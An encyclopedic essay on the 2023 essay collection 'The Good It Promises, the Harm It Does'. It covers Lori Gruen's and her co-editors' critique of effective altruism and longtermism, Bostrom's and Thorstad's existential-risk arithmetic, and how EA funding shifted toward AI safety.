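# Lori Gruen and "The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does" on longtermism and existential risk

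## Effective altruism's turn to the far future, and how the book came about (to 2022)

*The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* (2023) is a collection of essays against effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find where money or time does the most good. Activists and scholars wrote them, mostly from experience in animal advocacy, and much of the book concerns charities for farmed animals. Some parts, including a chapter by Lori Gruen and a coda by all three editors, discuss the movement's growing interest in the very distant future and in threats to human survival, including advanced AI.

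Gruen is a professor of philosophy at Wesleyan University, where she founded and coordinates Wesleyan Animal Studies. In animal ethics she is best known for "entangled empathy", which means attending to another creature's needs within one's existing relationship with it, rather than applying a general principle from outside. With Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School for Social Research in New York, she wrote *Animal Crisis* (2022), which connects the treatment of animals to social structures that also harm people. The third editor, Carol J. Adams, is a feminist scholar and activist who writes on interconnected forms of oppression and on the ethics of care. All three cared about the treatment of animals, a cause that EA had adopted early.

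### From poverty and factory farms to the far future

William MacAskill, one of the Oxford philosophers who started the movement, defined EA in *Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2017) as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the result. In practice, this requires comparing the good that different actions do. One common unit is the quality-adjusted life-year, which counts a year in perfect health as one and a year in poor health as less. A donor can use it to compare sparing ten people AIDS with sparing a hundred people severe arthritis. When outcomes are uncertain, effective altruists use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving a hundred lives has the same expected value as saving ten lives for certain.

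Comparisons of this kind first led the movement to focus on global poverty and animals in factory farms, where small donations seemed to do a lot of good. By 2018 the list had grown. The New Republic's *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Moral Emptiness of Effective Altruism* reports that MacAskill named three main problems in a talk that year, adding "existential risks" such as nuclear war to global health and factory farming.

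That last item reflected a view that MacAskill and another Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord, had begun to call longtermism. *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a collection from Oxford University Press, gives the usual definition, which is that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. A strong version makes it the top priority. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, states a view of this stronger kind more precisely, saying that in at least some of today's most important decisions, the morally best option is whichever is best for the long-term future. Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), describes the picture of history that goes with longtermism, in which humanity stands at a crossroads between destroying itself and a glorious future.

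### Bostrom's calculation

Much of the argument comes from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he defined an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential, where "humanity" means any intelligent life that began on Earth. The definition therefore covers some futures in which people survive, such as one where civilisation collapses and never recovers.

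To show why such risks might matter more than any others, Bostrom borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because only the second prevents all the generations that might have followed.

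Bostrom then put a number on those generations. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at a time. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or, at roughly a hundred years each, 10¹⁶ lives. Now suppose some project lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A millionth is 10⁻⁶ and a percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, one chance in a hundred million. The expected gain is

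10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

a hundred million, or a hundred times a million. Only human lives enter the sum.

Bostrom's less cautious estimate assumes that future minds run on computers and spread through space, which raises his lower bound to 10⁵² lives. He gave that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being right and considered reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰). The result is 10³⁰ expected lives. Bostrom printed a hundred billion times a billion, or 10²⁰, but at this scale the discrepancy hardly affects the argument. He wrote that one might conclude that the tiniest reduction in existential risk beats the certain saving of a billion lives. He proposed a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He denied that the rule was absolute, but he also wrote that altruism is too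 scarce for us to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects", which could easily sound dismissive to someone who runs an animal sanctuary.

The arithmetic is simple, but the conclusion depends on its premises, some of which Bostrom stated openly. He assumed that a life has the same value whenever it occurs, so that someone born in a million years counts as much as someone alive today. He also assumed that it makes no difference whether a person already exists or has yet to be brought into existence, so that extra happy lives add value to the world. One can accept the first assumption and reject the second. Many people have the intuition of neutrality, the view that adding happy people to the world is in itself neither good nor bad. For them, extinction is a catastrophe for those who die in it, but the 10¹⁶ people who never come to exist are not a further loss. If only the roughly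 eight billion people now alive are counted, the same risk reduction is worth about eighty lives.

The calculation also assumes that someone can estimate the probabilities. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and conceded that such figures "rely heavily on subjective judgment". Estimating the effect of a particular grant is even harder, because nobody has a method for telling a project that lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ from one that does nothing or raises it slightly.

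Finally, the benefit has to last. The philosopher David Thorstad opened a series of posts, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, with the problem of cumulative risk, which is that surviving this century secures the far future only if humanity also survives the centuries after it. If the risk stays at one in six per century permanently, averting a catastrophe now adds about six centuries of life on average, not ten million. At a billion lives per century, Bostrom's reduction of 10⁻⁸ is then worth about sixty lives. The expected benefit is therefore astronomical only if the danger is temporary, which is one reason the idea that humanity is at a crossroads matters so much to longtermists.

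### Ord, MacAskill and the place of AI

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He attributed the largest part of that risk, about one in ten, to unaligned AI, meaning systems whose goals conflict with what people want. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported that he put nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. These figures cover only extinction or irreversible collapse. Ord thought disasters that kill billions without ending civilisation were considerably more likely. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that the numbers show only "the right order of magnitude".

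Even so, they changed the argument. Bostrom's calculation multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous payoff, and many people distrust that kind of reasoning. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity within a century, working on it can be justified without counting 10¹⁶ future lives. The dispute is then about whether one in ten is close to correct.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* took the case for longtermism to a general readership in 2022. The book gives AI a prominent place, partly because it could entrench its controllers' values for a very long time. By then longtermism had institutional support. 80,000 Hours, the movement's career-advice organisation, argued in *The case for reducing existential risks* that civilisation's "first priority should be to survive", since survival keeps open the chance of solving everything else. The idea had also reached electoral politics.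 MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described the campaign of Carrick Flynn, who ran in a Democratic primary in Oregon on economic growth and preparedness for pandemics and other disasters. Expensive television advertising and talk of crypto money made local people suspicious, and Flynn lost.

### From a meeting in Miami to "Against 'Effective Altruism'"

The book began with a more immediate grievance, over funding. In February 2020, shortly before *The Precipice* came out, the Brooks Institute for Animal Law and Policy held a meeting in Miami, where sanctuary managers, vegan educators, directors of campaigns against factory farming and some academics got talking between sessions. As Crary recounted in *Letter to a Young Philosopher* (2020), a talk she gave that June, activists said that donors who followed EA's principles had cut their funding, or that the threat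 of a cut had pushed them into programmes at odds with their missions. One person suggested an edited volume, and another suggested that each contributor write a letter to an effective altruist. Crary's talk came from her letter.

These accounts are testimony, and neither the talk nor the article that grew out of it gives sums or names an organisation that lost money. Crary mentions that many advocates kept quiet for fear of alienating funders, which would explain the lack of detail. Without that detail, an outsider cannot judge how widespread the losses were.

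Crary set out the argument at length in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). It includes the institutional critique, a name economists and political theorists had already given to the objection that EA treats symptoms and leaves in place the institutions that cause suffering. Crary's version starts with measurement. EA's tools work best on single actions with quick, countable results, such as a medical treatment or a larger cage, and capture very little of a long campaign to change a law or an industry. Money guided by those tools therefore tends to go to what they can measure, which critics call measurability bias. Crary thought this was politically dangerous as well as inaccurate, because it hides the structural causes of misery and weakens the movements trying to remove them.

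Crary's evidence was the 2019 ratings of Animal Charity Evaluators, an EA-affiliated group that recommends animal charities. Of eight recommended organisations that dealt with farmed animals, six worked mainly on better conditions within industrial farming and two on structural change. The group explained that it was more confident in assessments of short-term welfare reforms than in those of long-term efforts at systems change. Eight charities in one year is a small sample, but together with that explanation it shows the preference Crary described, though not that the preference does harm. Crary granted that welfare reforms can lessen the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of the industry, but held that they might equally prolong it by leaving its principles unchallenged.

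Defenders of EA replied that if the movement has undervalued collective action, then by its own principles it should measure better and fund more of that action. Crary accepted part of this reply, and for this reason had called the institutional critique "the least threatening to EA" in 2020. The philosopher Brian Leiter disagreed, calling it "the really decisive one" in *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), on his widely read blog Leiter Reports.

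Crary wanted an objection that better metrics could not answer. She argued that values are part of social life, and that people need trained and engaged sensibilities to see them. She thought effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint and so lose the means of recognising what matters. Combined with the institutional critique, this becomes the claim that EA cannot properly assess efforts at social change at all. That is a much more ambitious claim, and it depends on a contested theory of value that most effective altruists would reject.

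The 2021 article also accused EA of "moral corruption", a charge missing from the talk. Crary meant that by urging people to "earn to give", or take highly paid jobs to donate more, effective altruists drew their money from an economic system that produced much of the suffering they wanted to relieve, and never questioned that system. She did not mean that they were insincere.

Crary's 2021 article does not discuss longtermism, and the institutional critique does not apply to it unchanged. Crary objected that EA favoured work that was near and measurable. Work on existential risk is neither, and its supporters often try to change laws and institutions, so an objection to it needed other grounds.

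### FTX and the editors' response

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 amid suspicions of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the most famous person to earn to give. According to an account in Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022), he wanted to work on animal welfare as a student, until MacAskill persuaded him over lunch that he would do more good by getting rich and giving the money away. Much of the money he gave went to causes concerned with the far future. The FTX Future Fund aimed to improve "humanity's long-term prospects", as Vice's *OK WTF Is Longtermism* reported, and its whole team, including MacAskill, resigned after the collapse. According to Crary's 2023 article, the fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, MacAskill's main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which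 he advised.

The three editors, Crary, Gruen and Adams (2022), responded on Oxford University Press's blog on 12 December with *The Predictably Grievous Harms of Effective Altruism*. They wrote that the crypto scandals had "started to expose [EA's] dangers" and argued that the fault lay in the movement's doctrine, not only in one donor. A philosophy that asks young people to make as much money as they can, and judges the result by the good it buys, gives them a reason not to look hard at where the money comes from.

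MacAskill had already replied to that criticism, according to an article on the collapse in The New Republic, by posting passages from his own book which say that ends do not always justify means and that it is "particularly important to avoid doing harm". The doctrine as written therefore forbade fraud. The editors have a stronger case about incentives, since the movement praised a fortune, assumed that advice and grants were compatible, and had little reason to investigate its benefactor. "Predictably" is harder to defend, because Crary's 2021 article had warned of complicity in a lawful economic system, not of theft from customers. The New Republic article came closer to that earlier warning when it objected that nobody can make a billion dollars harmlessly in an economy built on exploitation, an objection that would apply equally to an honest billionaire.

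## The book's case against longtermism, and the replies (2023 to 2025)

*The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* came out in early 2023, a few months after FTX collapsed, but very little of it is about the far future. In a review written as a guide for philosophy teachers, Daniel Weltman put eleven of the seventeen chapters under animal ethics. He found longtermism only in chapter 6, where Matthew Halteman mentions the millions that effective altruists spend on AI research; in chapter 15, by John Sanbonmatsu; and in the coda. Weltman regretted that the book covered longtermism so little, because he considered it the most "practically objectionable" part of effective altruism.

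The coda of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* is the only part of the book wholly about longtermism, and according to Weltman it treats the subject "in very broad terms". The contents list calls it "Future-oriented Effective Altruism: What's wrong with longtermism?", but Crary cited it in April 2023 as "Effective Altruism and Future Humans", which may have been a working title. Wilkinson quotes the editors as writing that longtermists "adopt substantial utilitarian commitments in arguing for maximizing the well-being of all", and Crary refers readers to the coda for a criticism of how longtermists think about animals. The editors give worked-out arguments only in chapters and articles that they signed separately.

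### Gruen on reform and revolution

Gruen's own chapter, "The Change We Need", is about reform and revolution. Richard Pettigrew, in his *Review of Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary, and Lori Gruen (eds.)*, connects it to a dispute among German socialists around 1900. Eduard Bernstein wanted to improve workers' lives step by step, and Rosa Luxemburg accused him of abandoning the goal of a different society. Proponents of the institutional critique accuse effective altruists of the same thing, and add that effective altruists may help a harmful system last by making it more bearable.

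Gruen found the attitude behind this in a remark by MacAskill. He thought effective altruists were unlikely to focus on correcting an injustice if they believed another action would do more good overall, even though the injustice would remain. Gruen took this as clear evidence of effective altruism's "inability to acknowledge injustice as bad".

The remark does not support that reading. MacAskill was predicting how people would choose between two worthwhile things, and a doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken leg does not deny that the leg is broken. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell similarly replied that a wrong can be bad without overriding everything else. Chappell (2023), in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, also offered the compromise that people may have special duties to resist injustice close to home, much as parents do to their children. They could meet those duties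 first and use EA's methods for any further good they do.

The compromise works only if the duties of justice are limited, as Chappell assumed. Someone who thinks that injustice runs through the whole economy will never finish fulfilling them. Gruen also has a better argument available than the one she drew from the remark. Anyone who ranks actions by total good will leave an injustice in place whenever the alternative does enough good, and longtermists nearly always have such an alternative. On Bostrom's figures, even a tiny reduction in existential risk does more good than almost any campaign against an existing wrong.

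Chappell had a more general answer to people who say that EA cannot recognise the need for systemic change. If their evidence suggests that pursuing such change is a better bet than the alternatives, Chappell argued, then EA's principles imply that people should pursue it, and otherwise the critics have no basis for preferring it. This is a good reply to anyone who recommends revolution for its results, but it has less force against someone who thinks that victims of injustice are owed a remedy even when the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

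Chappell also objected to the editors' claim, in their December 2022 post, that EA's metrics cannot capture historical injustices. He pointed out that effective altruists estimate the value of humanity's entire future, so the editors need to explain why the harms of racism would be harder to estimate than the harm of extinction. They could reply that neither estimate is any good, but that would also be an objection to longtermism and would need its own argument.

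Pettigrew gives to charities that EA groups recommend, but he rejected longtermism and wrote a paper against it. Effective altruists often dismiss revolution because they are in no position to bring it about. Pettigrew replied that, by their own standards, they don't need to be sure of success, because a small chance of a very good outcome can be worth more than a safe bet. Longtermists already reason this way when they fund projects that slightly raise the extraordinarily small probability of a long and happy future. Revolutions can go terribly wrong, but so can a very long future. He concluded that the two cases are analogous and that judging them depends entirely on the probabilities, about which he thought reasonable people could disagree.

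An effective altruist who funds projects with a small chance of preventing extinction cannot reject revolution merely because it is unlikely to succeed, and a revolutionary cannot reject longtermism for that reason either. A longtermist might still distinguish the two by saying that extinction is permanent and most revolutions are not. A revolutionary might point out that there is some record of past revolutions, whereas nobody has ever observed a project preventing human extinction. Pettigrew suggested that effective altruists should study communes and other small experiments, which could supply more evidence about alternative societies.

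The meaning of "revolution" also depends on which institution one wants to end. The law professor Gary Francione, who wants to abolish all use of animals, complained in Oxford Public Philosophy's *Animal Advocacy and Effective Altruism* that most of the book's contributors were reformers themselves, because they did not insist on veganism as a moral minimum. He described most of the essays as "just complaints about not getting funding".

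Sanbonmatsu's chapter, "Effective Altruism and the Reified Mind", blames capitalism more directly. Reification means treating relationships between people as if they were things with fixed properties, as when someone talks about a labour market as a force of nature. Sanbonmatsu argued that EA grows out of capitalism and spreads this way of thinking. For example, effective altruists list global health among the world's biggest problems, but he argued that poor people are ill because of "capitalist social relations". He attributed this blindness to "pervasive bad faith", and Dan Boscov-Ellen, another of Oxford Public Philosophy's reviewers, found this harsh judgment plausible.

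Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false, and a charge of bad faith is hard to answer with reasons. Sanbonmatsu also shares the longtermists' concern about existential catastrophe, though he disagrees with Ord and MacAskill about where the danger comes from. He expected the present system to collapse, starve billions of people and wipe out all animal life, which would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

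### Crary against the "point of view of the universe"

Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, which she published alone in April 2023, is the fullest argument against longtermism by any of the editors. Crary thought that longtermists add to ordinary EA the claims that humanity is at a crossroads and that extra happy lives make the world better. The second claim contradicts the intuition of neutrality. Crary argued that the whole dispute over neutrality is empty, rather than defending the intuition.

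Her reason extends her 2021 objection to judging from no particular standpoint. Both sides assume that one can compare anyone's wellbeing with anyone else's, across species and centuries, from what the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called "the point of view of the universe". Crary thinks that nobody can recognise a wrong such as racial oppression from that point of view. Recognising it requires knowing how the oppression began and what keeps it going, and oppressive institutions tend to hide the suffering they cause. In her view, whether an action is right depends on relationships of this kind, so a method that leaves them out cannot settle the question. She concludes that the method itself creates the puzzles of population ethics, the field that asks how to value possible people, and that the proper response is "to dissolve not solve them". If the question about extra lives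 has no content, Bostrom has no values to multiply.

Even if Crary is right about oppression, and a tally of pleasure and pain would miss much of what was wrong with slavery, the tally may still answer some questions. People can ask whether it would be bad for humanity to die out painlessly in 2100, and seem to understand the question, without thinking that the answer settles what anyone owes to anyone else. To show that the tally answers no question at all, Crary needs the further premise that wellbeing cannot be compared apart from its social history. That premise comes from her wider theory of value, and readers who share the theory have no use for Bostrom's numbers. Crary is entitled to reject the premises of his calculation, but doing so doesn't refute it, because readers who don't share her theory will find no mistake in it that they would recognise as one.

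Crary's practical criticisms also seem to rely on comparisons that her theory makes difficult. She is appalled that longtermists ask whether global heating will cause extinction or "only" kill billions, and the question is appalling partly because so many people would die. She also wants a "just and livable future", which implies that some futures are better than others for people not yet born. She could answer that social movements make such judgements from experience, without adding anything up. That seems plausible for the next few generations, but it is less clear how anyone could use experience to judge what would be good for people in the year 5000.

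Pettigrew questioned the description of effective altruists as detached. Those he knew reacted strongly to suffering, no matter whose it was, and he thought many of them were attempting a "view from everywhere" rather than from nowhere. On this account, they calculate because they sympathize with more people than they can help. Crary could accept this description and still say that sympathy without historical knowledge misleads.

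Wilkinson, who names both Crary and the three editors among his targets, asked what it costs to reject longtermism on moral grounds alone. He compared two outcomes. In one, people alive today have great lives and a much larger number of future people have lives that are merely okay. In the other, people today have okay lives and future people have great ones. With small numbers, the comparison might look like this:

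| | Present people | Future people | Total wellbeing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present, okay future | 10 people at level 10 | 1,000 people at level 5 | 5,100 | about 5.0 |
| Okay present, great future | 10 people at level 5 | 1,100 people at level 10 | 11,050 | about 10.0 |

The second outcome has more total and average wellbeing, spread slightly more evenly. Anyone who denies that it is better has to say that something besides the total, the average and equality matters. One serious candidate is that the future people in the two outcomes are different individuals, because large changes in policy alter who meets whom and when they have children. Nobody in the "okay future" would have been better off under the other policy, because they would never have existed. Wilkinson grants that this reason is compelling, but argues that acting on it leads to other conclusions that are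 hard to accept.

The comparison shows that the editors' complaint about utilitarian commitments is hasty, though it does not prove longtermism, which also requires that people today can improve the distant future. Wilkinson cites other philosophers who derive longtermism from theories that value average wellbeing or equality, and he notes that longtermism does not require that creating extra people be good. If vast numbers of people will exist anyway, their quality of life matters. Crary can still refuse to rank the two outcomes, but she would have to do so even in this simple case.

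Crary also worried that avoiding extinction would seem important enough to justify almost any means, including the deaths of millions. Wilkinson replies that longtermism, as he defines it, ranks outcomes but does not require people to bring about the best one by whatever means necessary. MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves defend a stronger version that does impose a duty, but only in decisions where no serious moral constraint stands in the way, such as where to give money. Crary knew that many longtermists oppose violence. She thought that they offered "frighteningly few safeguards", and someone convinced that the future depends on them will not hold back because of a definition in a philosophy paper.

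Some of Crary's best points don't depend on a special theory of value. She observed that Ord ranks climate change low partly because he expects it to cause extinction only indirectly, through political instability that makes other dangers worse. She asked why that should make it less urgent, since an indirect cause still adds to the total risk. A longtermist could answer that many people already work on climate change, so an extra grant adds less, but they would need evidence for this.

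Crary also cited a 2013 doctoral thesis in which Nick Beckstead, an Oxford longtermist, argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries were more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries were intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. As Crary pointed out, he did not withdraw the reasoning. The example shows how equal concern for everyone who will ever live can lead to very unequal treatment of people alive now.

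### Objections that accept the arithmetic

Wilkinson concluded that critics would do better to dispute the facts, and several have. Peter Singer, whose utilitarian writing inspired EA, doubted that this century is uniquely important. If it is, he argued, helping people escape poverty and get an education is about as likely as anything else to steer history well, and if it isn't, the help will still have been worthwhile. Crary rejected this too, because Singer keeps the method she objects to.

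A simple model makes Thorstad's point about cumulative risk exact. Suppose that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives has the value v. The chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)ⁿ, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20 per cent, this comes to 0.8v/0.2 = 4v. Now suppose someone removes all of this century's risk but no later risk. Humanity is certain to get this century, worth v, and then faces the same prospects as before, worth 4v. The total is 5v, so the gain is v, the value of a single century.

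The result holds for any constant level of risk. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. Surviving is worth v/r, counting this century and everything after it, so the gain is

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v.

In this model, a project that cuts the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century, whatever the level of risk. A more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. This is surprising, because people usually assume that making the world safer is worth more when the world is more dangerous. The gain can still be large, since a century contains billions of lives, but work on existential risk has to compete with other causes on cost and chance of success.

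Longtermists reply that the risk may later fall sharply. If it is 20 per cent this century and 0.1 per cent in every century after that, surviving this century is worth 1,000v, and removing this century's risk gains 200v, instead of the v it would gain if the risk stayed constant. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the gain drops to about 28v, because humanity would still have to get through the other nine. Longtermists don't need to be confident about any of this. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the risk will fall after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay constant, should value removing this century's risk at about 21v.

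A longtermist therefore needs a reason to expect the danger to fall soon to a very low level and stay there for many thousands of years. High estimates of the risk today are not such a reason, and nobody has a record of civilisations that passed through a dangerous period and became safe.

To calculate expected value, one first has to list the ways the future might go, and Pettigrew questioned the list longtermists use. The futures they discuss most come from a few prominent people or from science fiction, and he saw no reason to think that these cover the possibilities evenly. He thought liberation movements could help, because their members have long imagined societies organised differently. This gives Gruen and her co-editors a criticism that longtermists cannot set aside as a difference in moral theory, since a calculation that omits important futures is flawed whatever moral theory one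 holds.

### Animals in the far future

In a note to her 2023 article, Crary called longtermism's account of animals "particularly objectionable" and referred readers to the coda for details. Several writers sympathetic to longtermism agree there is a problem. In *Longtermism and Animals*, Browning and Veit (2025) found that almost all writing on longtermism refers to humans, and that the projects it proposes are ones that benefit humans.

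They think longtermists misapply their own argument. If the future matters because of how many people it will contain, it should matter at least as much because of the animals, who already outnumber people by orders of magnitude. Browning adds that humans kill more animals each year than the number of humans who have ever lived. Avoiding the conclusion would require giving animal welfare an implausibly low weight. O'Brien (2024) likewise argues that the basic case for longtermism applies to animals at least as well as to humans, and *Animals and Longtermism* (Horta and Rozas, 2024) would define longtermism to cover all sentient beings. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?*, a post on the movement's own forum, finds no way for a utilitarian longtermist to avoid putting animals first, though its author was not certain of either longtermism or utilitarianism.

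These writers make the neglect of animals look like a correctable mistake rather than part of longtermism itself, but correcting it could change a great deal. Browning points out that many animals suffer significantly on farms and in the wild. If their suffering outweighs the good in human and animal lives together, then v in Thorstad's model is negative, and a project that makes human survival more likely does harm unless people later treat animals much better or improve life in the wild. An effective altruist who cares about factory farming would have to settle whether the suffering does outweigh the good before deciding whether extinction is the worst thing that could happen.

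Several contributors to the book would still object, because they dislike counting animals in the first place. Krista Hiddema defends spending $600,000 to diagnose cancer in Esther, a pig who lived as a companion animal. Including trillions of future fish in the calculation would make that spending harder to justify.

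## Does work on existential risk take money and attention from present suffering? (2022 to 2026)

The $600,000 spent on Esther could have helped other animals, and so could the money effective altruists spend on AI. The diversion charge is that work on existential risk takes money and attention from humans and animals suffering now. It combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others. The first is that money has moved from relieving present suffering to work on existential risk, which funders' accounts might show. The second is that public attention has moved in the same way, which only studies of the public, the press and legislatures could establish. The third is that the money would have done more good where it was. Testing this requires comparing results.

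### Halteman's version and Chappell's complaint

The philosopher Matthew Halteman gave a careful version of the charge in chapter 6 of *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*. He wrote that a reasonable person could be forgiven for finding the cost of "possibly foiling a misaligned AI in fifty years" too high, and for suspecting that the millions of dollars involved would do more good elsewhere. He was questioning how much to spend on a long shot, since he added that the same person might still want to spend something on "s-risk", the risk of enormous future suffering. He also warned against counting only the interests of today's disadvantaged communities, because there will be disadvantaged communities in the future too.

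In *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, Chappell (2023) quoted Halteman as telling readers that it is "morally ill-advised" to put tens of millions of dollars into technological long shots while neglecting related injustices, and called this "vacuous moralizing". Chappell missed that the sentence in the chapter begins "One might object that". Halteman pointed this out in a reply, and Chappell apologised and eventually deleted the passage.

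More broadly, Chappell still objected that the book describes the harms of EA, mostly to activists who now find it harder to win grants, but never weighs them against the gains to others. Chappell says the word "trade-off" does not appear in it. Chappell also argued that people who lose grants would complain even if EA were doing everything right, so their complaints are not evidence that it is doing anything wrong. This is a fair criticism of the testimony behind much of the book, because losing a grant does not show that the money went to a worse use. But Halteman did discuss opportunity costs, and Chappell's review does not work out the costs and gains of existential-risk spending either.

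Halteman's "fifty years" now looks like the weakest part of his example. Alexander Berger, who runs the movement's largest funder, wrote in March 2026 that people who expected advanced AI soon had predicted its progress much better than he had. If the danger might arrive within a decade, it also threatens people who are poor or ill today.

### Where the money went

One early estimate put pledges to EA causes at $46 billion in 2021, and another put them at $30 billion in 2022. Donors' fortunes backed these pledges, so the sums depended on share and cryptocurrency prices. The estimates do not show how much any cause received.

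Actual giving was much smaller. In *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, a memo for the pledge organisation Giving What We Can, Moore (2026) estimated that EA-aligned groups moved about $1.2 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. Half of the 2025 total came from Berger's organisation, Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. It gave about $500 million (roughly 50 per cent) to reducing global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI, about $350 million (35 per cent) to global health and about $100 million (10 per cent) to animal welfare.

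Open Philanthropy (2024) reported that it had revised its priorities to expand its work on catastrophic risks. Its spending on technical AI safety then more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Open Philanthropy (2025) also acknowledged that the wider movement's growing focus on these risks was creating "some challenges" for projects in global health and wellbeing.

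However, a cause can lose part of its share and still receive more money. Moore's estimates for the whole movement give an example:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $1,200m | $2,000m |
| Share for catastrophic risks | 20% | 30% |
| Money for catastrophic risks | $240m | $600m |
| Share for everything else | 80% | 70% |
| Money for everything else | $960m | $1,400m |

The other causes' share of funding fell by ten percentage points, although the amount they received rose by $440 million. The shares are rough, and animals may have gained much less than the total increase implies, because a large part of it came from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directed money only to global health.

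The extra $440 million does not rule out displacement. If catastrophic risks had kept their 20 per cent share in 2025, everything else would have received $1.6 billion, or $200 million more than it did. This assumes donors would have given $2 billion anyway. If some of them gave only because they were worried about AI, their money was never available for anything else. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for instance, exists largely to reduce catastrophic risks, and *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) classed 86 per cent of its funding as AI work, so that money seems unlikely to have gone to hens otherwise.

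Chappell made a similar point about a contributor who took rising consumption of animal products as proof that EA had failed, although EA funders had given over $144 million to animal causes. Consumption might have risen faster without that money. In both cases, the useful comparison is with what would otherwise have happened, not with the year before.

To show that work on existential risk displaces other giving, a critic would need to find a budget that a funder cut, or a good application it refused, to pay for that work. Coefficient Giving tries to make an extra dollar do about as much good in any of its funds by shifting money to those that offer better returns. Berger acknowledged that it still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions", but did not say how large they were. He also reported that nearly every fund had a bigger budget in 2026.

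The period after FTX collapsed looks worse for animals. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, compiled grants from several EA funders, and a reader calculated that between 2022 and 2024 funding fell by 23 per cent for animal welfare, 9 per cent for global health and 13 per cent for longtermist work. Because longtermist funding also fell, the money lost to animal welfare cannot simply have moved there. Jacco first thought that AI was taking money from global health in 2025, but later disowned some of the post's observations as fuller data came in. The clearest decline may have been in work on existential risks other than AI. Jacco found that Open Philanthropy's funding for this work was roughly steady, but a reader replied that several well-known research groups in the field had shrunk.

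Farmed-animal advocacy also has donors outside EA. Stray Dog Institute's *State of the Movement 2024* counted $259.6 million of spending by 211 organisations in 2024, about 30 per cent more than in 2021. Only 3 per cent of it, less than $8 million, went to direct help such as sanctuaries, rescue and veterinary care. The book's contributors who defend sanctuaries are right that sanctuaries get very little, but within this budget sanctuaries compete with corporate campaigns and lobbying, not with AI research.

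Funding for global health has done better. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its near-term commitment to GiveWell's grants to $1 billion, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). GiveWell committed $418 million in grants in 2025 and had passed $400 million halfway through 2026. But governments were cutting foreign aid at the same time, so poor people may still have received less help overall.

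### What the money would have bought

Even if nobody cut a budget for present causes, the money spent on existential risk might have done more good if it had gone to them. The EA Animal Welfare Fund (2025) reported that a grant of $28,500 helped to ban cages for 270,000 hens in Slovenia, or about eleven cents a hen. The fund was $11.6 million short of its plans for 2026, a gap equal to about 7 per cent of what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Few critics have a better example than the Slovenian grant of what the AI money could have done, but it comes from the fund's own appeal for donations, and other people's work presumably contributed to the ban.

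Supporters of AI safety can't point to a result that is as easy to count. Berger's letter describes a training programme that began with five fellows after a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 and now takes around 100 people at a time. The programme reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This shows that the grant helped to build a profession, but not that the profession has made a catastrophe less likely.

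A rough calculation shows how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that a health charity can save a life for $5,000. The $157 million would then save 31,400 lives. If only the eight billion people now alive count, spending it on AI safety does equally well when it lowers the probability of extinction by

31,400 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000004,

or four in a million. Taking Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, the money would have to reduce it from 10 per cent to 9.9996 per cent. Supporters will think that this is a very low bar. A critic can reply, as with Bostrom's figures, that nobody could detect such a small change. Counting animals raises the bar if the money could have gone to hens, and counting future people lowers it.

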